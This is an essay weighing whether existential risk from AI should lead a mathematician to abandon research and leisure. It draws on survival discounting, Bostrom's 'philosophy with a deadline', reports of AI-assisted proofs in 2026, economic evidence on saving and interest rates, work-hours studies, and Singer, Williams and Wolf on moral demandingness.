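| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Value left after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

The top row is roughly the number theorist's estimate, with her one-in-ten chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years. If her theorem takes twenty years to become useful, the danger reduces its value by about 7%. That should trouble her less than the chance that the conjecture is false, or that nobody ever finds a use for it. The lower rows are for people far more pessimistic than she is. A 2% yearly risk means a 45% chance of catastrophe within thirty years, and a 10% yearly risk means a 96% chance.

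The Friday concert loses almost none of its value even in the bottom row, because the chance of a catastrophe before the end of the evening is about 0.03%. Someone who worries that results will come too late therefore has a reason to drop a twenty-year research programme and go to more concerts, which is the opposite of "don't do anything fun because we might die". The discount also applies to admirable projects outside mathematics, such as a slow search for a cancer drug. It doesn't reduce what the number theorist gets from her work on the day she does it.

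Under the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is concentrated in a limited period, after which humanity is safe. If the whole 10% risk falls within the next thirty years, the discount stops growing after that, so a theorem that first becomes useful in 2300 keeps 90% of its value, the same as one that becomes useful in 2060. If the risk instead stayed at 0.35% a year, the theorem for 2300 would keep only 38%.

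Whether it makes sense to wait depends partly on whether the risk is constant or temporary. Under a constant risk, each ten-year delay reduces a project's value by about 3.5% at the number theorist's rate and 65% at a rate of 10% a year. But if the danger is temporary and nobody would use the theorem until the danger was over, a delay doesn't change the chance that someone will be alive to use it. People would have the theorem for ten years less, which might be a small loss if she could spend those years helping humanity survive.

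### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom argued for this kind of delay in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage headed "Philosophy with a deadline". The passage opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows two things about the winner, "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't." In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Häggström (2014) expected the joke to anger his fellow mathematicians and urged them to keep reading.

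Bostrom doesn't say that the medallists' theorems are unimportant. He thinks of a discovery as an act that moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so the discoverer deserves credit only for the time gained:

value of a discovery = value per year of having the result × years gained

If people will use a theorem for a thousand years, but somebody else would have proved it three years later, the first proof adds three years of use. Bostrom accepts that getting a result even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable when people apply it at once. It can also be valuable when further work depends on the result, but only if that work is important and urgent. We then have to compare the gain with what the same talented person could have done instead.

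Bostrom expected machines, or people with enhanced minds, to become much better than today's thinkers at fundamental questions. So he suggested that people leave some of the eternal questions to these "more competent successors" for a while and concentrate on making sure those successors exist. He softened the proposal in a footnote, saying that he wasn't telling everyone to give up pure mathematics and that it is probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity freely. Only some of the best minds, he said, might want to change what they work on "at the margin".

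The risk of catastrophe reduces the years gained as well. If the next person would find the proof *D* years later, the expected number of years in which humanity is alive to benefit from the earlier one is

[1 − (1 − h)ᴰ] / h

A fifty-year lead is worth about 46 years of use at the number theorist's rate, 32 years at 2%, and 10 years at 10%.

The two considerations reinforce each other for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. If AI destroys humanity within ten years, people will have had at most ten years to use her theorem. If instead AI is safe and becomes brilliant at mathematics within ten years, it will find the theorem without her. Her finding it now gives people much more than an extra decade to use it only if humanity survives and AI stops improving before it can do her job.

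Häggström called Bostrom's view "wise and balanced" but found a puzzle in it. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that neither influenced the other, that the second proof added nothing, and that the next proof would have taken ten more years. Together the two groups brought the result forward by ten years, but by Bostrom's formula each group's work was worthless, because the other group would have supplied the proof anyway.

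The puzzle makes it hard to assign credit afterwards. It matters less to someone choosing a problem, because neither group knew beforehand what the other would do. If one group thought its rivals had a 30% chance of success, it could expect to gain about seven years.

A reader commenting on Häggström's post raised a more practical difficulty, which is that results are useful in combination with other results. Google's early method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was by then almost a century old. The reader wrote that proving the theorem fifty years later would have made no difference to Google, but proving it two hundred years later would have. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked that out at the time. Häggström replied that researchers have to set priorities despite such uncertainty and already do. Without any view of what matters, a mathematician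 would have no reason to prefer the Riemann hypothesis to the question of whether some arbitrary range of numbers contains an odd or even number of primes.

### The theorems of 2026

Bostrom's advice depended on a prediction that more capable minds would soon take over the work, and in theorem-proving they now have. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list to count the famous open problems solved each year. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 they solved ten, all with AI, and three more claimed solutions, also found with AI, were not yet on the list.

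The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and came with no readable paper. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035.

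Suppose that in early November another number theorist had been confident of proving the hypothesis by 2030. Based on the forecast, she would have expected to bring the proof forward by five years, but she would not have brought it forward at all. Even someone who had proved it in 2016, after a lifetime's work, would have brought it forward by only ten years.

AI is also solving less famous problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers covering every area of mathematics. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, Hart (2026) judged from early indications that much of the work was correct but "appallingly written". The number theorist's conjecture could easily be in the next batch. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), does not expect that he will ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to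 prove it".

Experts had expected people to keep their lead for longer. In February the Fields medallist Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'". Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) quoted his view with the warning that things could change quickly. A mathematician using Bostrom's formula then would probably have overestimated the years gained.

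So Bostrom was right about the final step, the proof of a well-known problem, but he seems less obviously right about the work that comes before it. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the new argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes the same point about AI systems in general, since their training data include the theories that mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. If every number theorist had stopped work in 2014, Claude would have had less to build on and the proof might have come later, though nobody knows by how much.

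Bostrom could accept this. He wanted only some people to move, and he considered foundational work valuable when the work that built on it was urgent. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was not obviously urgent, since almost nobody doubted it and mathematicians had already spent a century working out what would follow if it was true.

It is also unclear whether mathematics that people do in 2027 will help later machines in the same way. Machines now help mathematicians too. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Alex Kontorovich says in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that a week later mathematicians used the model's technique to settle a separate question called the sum-product problem. Later results build on earlier ones, which is a good reason to produce the earlier ones soon, but a weaker reason than it used to be for people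 to produce them.

### Why mathematicians carry on

Many mathematicians reply that theorems were never their main product. Klainerman compares two nineteenth-century results about fifth-degree equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve them, and Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

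Kevin Buzzard gives a recent example in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). Mathematicians classify elliptic curves, a family of equations, partly by "rank", which measures how plentiful their rational solutions are. A curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation of how its discoverers had found it. Newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze commented, "We didn't learn anything really."

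Tao describes problem-solving as a series of stages. Someone finds a proof, checks it, and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and eventually work it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly accelerated finding and checking proofs, and Tao expects a backlog at the later stages. He adds that many applications become possible only after a proof is part of the standard theory.

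On this account, much of the useful information is still missing when a computer certifies a proof. Nobody has read the 17 million lines, and Alpöge estimates that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. A mathematician might extract the central idea two years before anyone else would have. By Bostrom's own formula, that gives her a reason to explain proofs, even when she has little reason to look for them.

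But machines may soon explain proofs well too. Tao expects their writing to improve considerably, though he thinks the final stage will be the hardest to automate. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that proves new theorems and then produces textbooks and video lectures about them. It says that such a system could help people as a good teacher does, but argues that generating mathematical text can never play the cognitive role of reasoning about mathematics.

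Once someone publishes a piece of information, everybody has access to it, but each person still has to understand it for herself, whatever machines can do. A machine can explain to her why a theorem is true without her grasping it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, compares mathematics to dancing. Machines could not take over all the dancing while there were still people, because people dance for the sake of doing it. If the number theorist values mathematics in this way, she loses little when a computer proves a theorem before she does. She also loses little to the survival discount, because the understanding comes while she works.

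Achievement is harder to defend. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) tells young mathematicians that the core of what they love "was never about being the first to finish". That may be true of the core, but many of them also wanted to finish first. Buzzard knows a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it on its first attempt, which made the student wonder what the point was. Climbing a mountain is still difficult when there is a cable car to the top, but the climber can't claim to be the first to get there. The number theorist could likewise be proud of a proof she found unaided, but she would have to give up hope of contributing something new.

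Häggström considered this kind of defence twelve years earlier and rejected it. He wrote that the value of a discovery may lie mainly in the process, and that it may matter that an ordinary human being goes through it, but he thought this sounded arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic". He could see the argument's appeal for music or novels, whose audiences may prefer human authors, and admitted that games between chess programs thrilled him far less than games between grandmasters. But hardly anyone outside the profession can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so defending mathematics this way is close to asking taxpayers to fund it because mathematicians enjoy it.

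Some people on social media have accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts now that they are losing. Buzzard thinks this is unfair, since specialists have known for decades that the best theorems also bring new understanding. Evidence for this goes back to at least 1994, when William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math."

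Thurston's essay shows that the defence is sincere, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about taxpayers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) comes closer by arguing that research gives mathematicians a kind of judgment that society needs to use mathematics well and to ask new questions. Although this is a weak reason to pay for any particular proof, it is a good reason to pay for a healthy community of mathematicians, at least while people still have to decide what to do with the machines' results.

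The number theorist still has a good reason to do mathematics, but it is closer to her reason for going to the concert than it was a year ago. If she wants to defend the work as a job, she can point to her teaching or her work explaining the new proofs. It has become harder to justify working on the conjecture on the ground that the world needs her to settle it.

### How people behave when they expect disaster

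If people apply something like the survival discount to their own decisions, those who expect a catastrophe should save less and spend more. The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect during the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for postwar American saving. He hypothesized that a greater threat reduces how far ahead people plan and makes them less willing to put off spending.

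Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) then compared nineteen developed countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the rate of net private saving. Slemrod controlled for other influences on saving, but that is hard to do with only nineteen countries. Countries where more people feared war may also have differed in ways he didn't measure, and the effect is suspiciously large.

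He and the political scientist Bruce Russett then studied individuals. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save, and the link remained after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence, because it can compare people who live in the same country under the same pension system. It still can't establish that fear caused the low saving, since people with no savings may feel gloomier about everything.

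Some of the fears were strong enough to justify a large response. In 1989, 29% of respondents put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. If they believed that such a war would kill them and that the risk would stay as high in the following decade, a pension twenty years away should have been worth at most a quarter of its face value to them. But fear cannot have been the main influence on saving, because Americans saved less during the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended.

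Economists now look for a similar effect in interest rates. When people expect to die soon they have less reason to lend, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to become much richer also have less reason to save. The usual formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future. A yearly chance of extinction raises ρ by about the same amount. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) gives an example in which ρ is 1% and σ is 1. Growth of 1% a year then produces an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30%, which some people expect from advanced AI, produces 31%.

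Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They inferred that either advanced AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. They tested the assumed link between expected growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from several countries and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

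That test supports the part of the theory about growth. For the part about extinction, they relied on economic models and earlier research into mortality and saving. A rise in rates also could not show whether investors expected growth or extinction, because either expectation pushes rates up.

Low interest rates are also little evidence about whether investors share moderate fears like the number theorist's. Her estimated risk of 0.35% a year would add about a third of a percentage point to the interest rate. If the danger ended after thirty years, it would add only about a fifth of a point to the yearly rate on a fifty-year loan. Changes that small are hard to separate from the other influences on interest rates. The low rates of 2023 are evidence against a widespread belief in a 10% yearly risk, but many investors could have shared her estimate.

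More recent evidence points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bonds around thirty releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. Rates should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth or a higher chance of extinction.

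In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, so a lower chance of one doesn't show that investors felt safer. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations unrelated to survival. AI might enrich wealthy households, who save more, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They checked that the result didn't depend on just two or three releases and that other economic news didn't explain it, but they say their data can't show which explanation is correct.

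People who expect AI to transform the economy may have a reason to save more. In a model by Maresca (2025), households build up wealth before advanced AI arrives because wealth will give them a strategic advantage afterwards, and they accept lower returns to do so. Fear of being left poor after automation could therefore hide the effect that fear of the world ending has on saving.

The evidence about people's private plans is mostly anecdotal. A popular story says that nuclear strategists at RAND, an American research institute, never paid into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to need them, but a source for it is hard to find. In online discussions of AI risk, one 34-year-old reported saving less for retirement, no longer putting off things they had always wanted to do, and being less likely to have biological children. Another person had decided against having children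 because they didn't want their children to die early. People who join such discussions are unusually worried. The 34-year-old expected AI either to destroy humanity or to make life much better, so they may have been saving less as much out of hope as out of fear.

Students' doubts in 2026 were mainly about being replaced. Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. Quanta Magazine's reporter saw anger and frustration in the room. Buzzard knows a postdoctoral researcher who is thinking of leaving mathematical research because of what it is about to become. These people are responding to something like Bostrom's deadline rather than to a fear of extinction.

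## Whether rest, play and curiosity help to reduce risk

Some people who accept the priority argument deny that an hour spent at a concert or on a conjecture is lost to risk reduction. They say that people who rest and enjoy themselves do better work, so giving up fun would leave the world less safe. Others defend curiosity in the same way, saying that research done with no practical aim often turns out to be useful. If both claims are true, the number theorist may be able to keep going to concerts and working on her conjecture without rejecting any premise of the argument for stopping.

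### Shells and working hours

The best evidence about rest comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government suspended its limits on working hours in 1914, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee on the workers' health, which sent investigators to the factories to find out whether such long hours produced more shells. The committee reported that none of the employers it knew of who had tried shorter hours wanted to return to longer ones.

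Pencavel (2014) reanalysed the investigators' figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*. The main set has 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers at one large factory, mostly from 1916. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less until output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

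For the same total hours, output was also about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, so workers could have had 22 more free hours a week without slowing the war effort. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) adds that a long week can harm the work people do afterwards, because it leaves them too little time to recover.

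The factories had reason to count output carefully because they paid most workers by the piece. But the sample is small, and workers in wartime may have pushed through tiredness that would have slowed them in peacetime. The figures may also understate the damage from long hours, since they leave out people who were absent because the hours had made them ill.

The evidence from shell-making is harder to apply to intellectual work. Pencavel expects fatigue to set in at different points in different kinds of work. A mathematician might tire sooner than a shell-maker, and she can spend Monday correcting mistakes she made while tired on Saturday.

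The study offers less reassurance to people who work ordinary hours. A second set of figures covers 43 women who cut rough shell forgings weighing up to about 140 pounds to length. More than half of the women worked 45 hours a week or less, and their output rose in proportion to their hours. This evidence suggests that if the number theorist left mathematics and worked 40 hours a week on preventing pandemics, taking another three hours off for a concert would lose about three hours' output. The concert would leave her output unchanged only if she was already working more than about 60 hours a week.

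### Burnout

Overwork may do more damage by driving people out of the field. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg described a survey of people who work on problems such as AI safety. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 52% said that psychological problems had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

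Clearer Thinking, an organisation that Greenberg founded, had put out an open call for what appears to be the same survey. People who have struggled are more likely to answer a call like that, so the true rates may be lower. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* cover effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to find and do whatever does the most good. Many of them work on existential risk. Depression and anxiety were the most common problems in the survey's 352 responses, but the results don't show the true rates either, because the survey's purpose was to learn about members who were struggling rather than to measure how many there were.

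*Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism, says there is no known comparison of the movement's members with similar people outside it. Young academics also report a lot of anxiety and exhaustion, so insecure jobs and competition may explain as much of the members' distress as fear of extinction does.

There are plenty of anecdotes about burnout in the effective altruism (EA) movement. In the discussion of *My model of EA burnout*, one participant recalled about twenty conversations on the subject over five years, mostly with established members of the movement. Many of these people said burnout had wrecked at least a year of their lives, and none said it wasn't a problem.

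The risk of losing a year to burnout doesn't always make long hours a mistake. Suppose the number theorist works 60 hours a week instead of 50 for five years. If the extra hours are as productive as the rest, she gains a year of work, and losing a year to burnout cancels that gain only if the burnout is certain to happen. If the extra hours are a quarter as productive, she gains three months, and a rise of 25 percentage points in her chance of burnout is enough to cancel that. Nobody knows how much the extra ten hours a week would raise her chance of burnout.

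Rest may also be the wrong remedy for burnout. Another participant in the *My model of EA burnout* discussion blamed burnout on feeling responsible for far more than one can change. Others described people who wear themselves out living by values they have absorbed from those around them. If they are right, a number theorist who, out of duty, leaves a subject she loves for work she is poorly suited to would be especially at risk.

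Even people who think the danger is extreme advise each other to slow down. Nate Soares, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* partly to help readers feel that they are still worthwhile human beings "if they stop working before they literally drop". He advises them to get as much done as possible over the years, rather than today, because people "will be measured only by what actually happens". On that view, exhaustion and pleasant evenings matter only for their effect on the outcome.

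A productivity coach takes a gentler view in *You're enough* (2025). The coach respects people who do the most impactful work they can, whether for 70 hours a week, 30 because they have a child at home, or 15 because they are ill. The coach doesn't want long hours to become the community's standard.

### Scientists with hobbies

A bolder claim is that play improves the work itself. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues compared how often scientists at different levels of success had artistic or craft hobbies. According to Marginal Revolution's *Top scientists are more artistic* (2015), the average scientist was no more likely than anyone else to have such a hobby. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences were 1.7 times as likely as the average scientist, members of Britain's Royal Society 1.9 times, and Nobel laureates 2.85 times. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022),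 in *What many Nobel laureates have in common*, conclude that successful innovators take a broader path than experts usually recommend.

This is only a correlation, and the groups are hard to compare. Inside Science reports that the data on prizewinners came from biographies and obituaries, while the data on ordinary scientists came from a 1936 survey of a scientific society and the data on the public from a 1982 government survey. Biographers look for hobbies that people filling in a survey may not think to mention. People who work several jobs may have no time for hobbies, and unusually energetic people may do more of everything.

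Even if hobbies do help, the finding is about arts and crafts. It might give the number theorist a reason to take up a craft such as pottery, but it isn't evidence about whether number theory would help her prevent pandemics.

### Useless knowledge

The best-known defence of curiosity is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939). In it, Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither cared whether their work would be useful.

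Flexner also notes that mathematicians developed group theory out of curiosity, and that physicists later based the quantum theory of spectroscopy on it. Carl Friedrich Gauss didn't dare to publish his non-Euclidean geometry for a quarter of a century, yet Einstein could not have developed relativity without it. As a medical student, Paul Ehrlich neglected his dissections, covered his desk with spots of coloured dye and told his professor he was just trying things out. A fellow student then used Ehrlich's methods to stain bacteria and tell them apart. This example is the most relevant to reducing risk because bacteriology has helped protect people from epidemics.

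Such a list is weak evidence because Flexner began with the successes and worked backwards. A fairer test would take all the mathematics published in, say, 1865 and count how much of it anyone has used since. People have forgotten most of the rest, so nobody writes essays about it. Flexner admits that giving researchers freedom will support some "harmless cranks" and that the waste "looks prodigious". He answers that the benefits of bacteriology dwarf everything wasted in developing it. They surely do, but bacteriology is one of the successes. Flexner made no comparison like Root-Bernstein's, which at least set the laureates against ordinary scientists.

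Some of his examples also fit the argument badly. By his own account, the founders of probability theory wanted to make sense of gambling, which is a practical aim, and an important way of spinning rayon came from an accident in a factory. He gives Marconi little credit because radio was "inevitable", but doesn't ask, as Bostrom would, how soon somebody else would have found Maxwell's theory.

Useful research doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since it may be useful to the wrong people. Flexner praises the physicists who learned, out of sheer curiosity, to release the energy in the atom. Six years after his essay, the United States used that energy to destroy Hiroshima.

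### Curiosity with a deadline

About thirty years passed between Maxwell's theory and Marconi's first radio signals. Delays like that are a serious problem if the research is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the number theorist's one-in-ten risk is spread evenly over the next thirty years. A discovery that takes twenty years to become useful can remove at most a third of the risk, and one that takes thirty years can't remove any. Either loss is much larger than the 7% survival discount on a theorem with a twenty-year delay, because a safeguard is useless against danger that has already passed.

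Flexner doesn't claim that undirected research always does better. He describes how Ehrlich later turned "fiercely" on syphilis and kept at it until he found a drug, salvarsan. He puts Frederick Banting's discovery of insulin in the same class. Both men had a practical goal and drew on knowledge that others had gained without one. When time is short, it makes sense to use existing knowledge, because most additions to it will help only later generations.

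Researchers can aim at a goal only if they have some idea of what would achieve it. If nobody understands a danger well enough to say what would prevent it, someone who is curious about it may do more good than someone following a detailed five-year plan. This is a good argument for letting people explore how AI systems work or how viruses spread. It is a much weaker argument for studying prime numbers, because the problem a number theorist most wants to solve is very unlikely to be the one that would most reduce existential risk.

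In "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge", Abraham Flexner says that a symphony or a mathematical truth needs no justification beyond the satisfaction it brings, and that he does not defend his institute "for a moment" on the ground that its work will prove useful. People who cite the essay to show that curiosity is useful are using an argument that he thought scholars did not need.

### Only as much fun as pays for itself

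Even if everything people claim for rest is true, the instrumental defence justifies leisure only when it adds at least as much to a person's work as it takes away. If the munitions figures applied to the number theorist, she would have no excuse for stopping at 40 hours of work a week. A week with 63 hours of work and 56 hours of sleep still leaves 49 hours, which is plenty for a concert. But she would have to choose her pleasures by their effect on her work, and take a nap instead of hearing a string quartet if the nap helped more.

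Someone working to reduce existential risk can't know exactly how much rest she needs to work well. If she tries to get by on as little as possible, she will keep testing whether she could manage with less, and may discover her limit by passing it. It would be wiser to rest well beyond what she thinks she needs, though the purpose of the extra rest would still be to support her work.

The defence also weakens as the expected date of the danger gets closer. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* points out that with little time left, the benefits of luxuries such as friendship and love may not make up for the hours they take. If a four-week holiday made the number theorist 5% more productive, she would need 80 weeks of work to recover the lost time, so she should skip it if she expects a catastrophe within a year. A free Sunday would still be worth taking, because she would recover the time within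 the week. She should first give up pursuits that take years to make up for the time spent on them, such as learning the cello, though she might reasonably keep some in case she is wrong about the date.

Even if we have decades to spare, the defence gives the wrong reason for friendship. If you told a friend in hospital that your visit would improve your output, your friend could reasonably be hurt, even if you were right. And if a pill restored you as well as an evening with friends does, the defence would give you no reason to prefer the friends. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* similarly criticises living a normal life to attract recruits to the cause, which means working on the appearance of self-care "rather than actually having a life".

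The Centre for Effective Altruism gives two reasons for people in the movement to look after themselves. The first is that they are sentient beings, so their wellbeing matters whether or not it improves their work. The second is that a community in poor mental health is unlikely to achieve its goals.

### More than one goal

Julia Wise has run Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019), she writes that she wants to improve the world and also wants to enjoy time with her children, be a good spouse and feel close to her friends. She doesn't try to justify these personal goals by their results. She has a rough plan for dividing her time and money among all her goals, with Sunday morning for making pancakes for her children and Monday morning for work.

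If Wise gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends. She doesn't ask whether it was the most cost-effective donation, because she gave it to support her friend. She keeps a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she lets the evidence decide where that money goes.

On this view, the number theorist can explain her Friday evening much more simply. She goes to the concert because she likes string quartets, and she doesn't have to show that it helps anyone survive. The same applies to the conjecture if she works on it because she wants to know the answer. She doesn't have to justify one goal by showing that it serves another.

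One reader of Wise's essay objected that an unlimited goal will not stay within the limits set for it. Somebody who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible can always use another hour for it, and so will keep having to justify the time spent on other goals. The reader suggested treating those other goals as self-compassion, which such a person could accept as a practical necessity, but this is again the instrumental defence, since it justifies them by their usefulness to the larger goal.

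A goal doesn't take priority over the rest of a person's life just because it is unlimited, though the objection may describe how some people feel. The number theorist could always use another hour for mathematics too, and nobody concludes that time spent on risk reduction must be justified by its benefit to number theory. Anyone who thinks that risk reduction should take priority over other goals needs a further premise about what morality requires, such as premise 5 of the argument for stopping. Another reader of the essay supplied one, arguing that people have no good reason to care more about their own families or local arts groups than about anyone else, but made an exception for whatever a healthy personal life really needs.

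Having several goals doesn't determine how much to devote to each, and a selfish person could use the idea to excuse doing almost nothing for others. Wise later commented that she would now make it clearer that significant resources should go toward improving the world. She suggests giving about 10% of income, which she thinks is substantial but manageable on a nonprofit salary. She sets the amount once a year so she doesn't have to weigh every lunch with a friend against somebody's life.

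Ten per cent is a conventional limit, and someone who believes that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of dying out could easily think the limit too low. To defend any limit against that person, the number theorist must explain why morality lets people keep part of their lives for their own projects even when they could do more good by giving it up.

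## How much sacrifice morality can demand

Suppose an hour of reducing existential risk would do more good than an hour of music or number theory, and a number theorist is well suited to reducing risk. If people must use each hour where it does the most good, she has to give up both music and number theory. Many philosophers think that requires too much of her. The *demandingness objection* holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much of people. Philosophers have mostly debated it in connection with poverty.

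### The drowning child

At least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter in November 1971. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to do far more for them. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. He explained this with a principle that comes in two strengths:

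- **Strong:** if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it.
- **Weak:** if you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, you ought to do it.

Both principles apply whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and whether or not other people could help too. Under the strong principle, which Singer thinks is correct, people should keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. They ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, resting only so that they don't wear themselves out. The weak principle requires less, but Singer thought it would still rule out buying new clothes just to look well dressed. He later admitted that the weak principle is easy to evade, since someone could sincerely believe that dressing well is morally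 significant.

If 50 hours of work saves one life, as one of the earlier assumptions about risk reduction implies, then spending three hours at a concert means giving up a 6% chance of saving somebody. Hearing a string quartet is hardly as important as that, so under the strong principle the number theorist should skip the concert. The weak principle is harder to apply. Missing one concert may not be a morally significant loss, but never hearing music again surely is. She could therefore have no good objection to skipping any particular concert and still be right to refuse to give up all of them.

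Singer's conclusion would abolish concerts, but he accepts conclusions of that kind, so pointing this out doesn't refute him. He saw no reason to count them against his argument rather than against people's ordinary moral standards. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain why people may keep something for themselves.

### A life of one's own

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, based his objection to utilitarian demands for sacrifice on what he called commitments. People have tastes, such as a liking for good food, but they can also be committed to a person, a cause or a career, and may build their lives around it. A utilitarian adds up everyone's satisfactions, including the agent's own, and tells her to drop her project if doing so would produce a greater total. Williams thought it absurd to expect someone to "step aside" from such a project because of a calculation. Her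 actions would no longer come from her own convictions, so he described the demand as an attack on her integrity.

Williams objects to treating mathematics, the project at the centre of her life, as one satisfaction among many, which she should give up whenever other people's satisfactions outweigh it. He isn't relying on how miserable she would be without it, because a utilitarian could include that misery in the total and still tell her to stop.

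This argument is a better defense of working on the conjecture than of going to the concert. The number theorist has wanted to settle the conjecture since graduate school, whereas a Friday concert may only satisfy a taste, and Williams allows that utilitarians can reasonably weigh many ordinary projects against other people's interests. A rule that covered only working hours had the opposite result, since it let her go to the concert but not work on the conjecture.

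Williams accepted that personal convictions can be outweighed. In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim can save the rest of a group of villagers from execution by shooting one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. His argument shows that the number theorist could lose more by giving up mathematics than a sum of satisfactions would suggest, but it doesn't establish how many lives would justify that loss.

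Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, asked whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. A person who spends all their time feeding the hungry is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand. They might play golf if it secured a big donation to Oxfam, but they would have to be ready to stop when it no longer helped. Wolf thinks people can't care deeply about an activity if they must be ready to give it up in this way. She hopes people would try to solve, for example, "some outstanding problem in abstract algebra" mainly for reasons other than moral ones.

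Wolf also fears that such a saint would be humourless or bland. Adams (1984) replied that real saints are nothing like that. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, and an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of saints than gloom. This fairly corrects Wolf's portrait, but a joyful saint would still have no time for pursuits such as playing the oboe.

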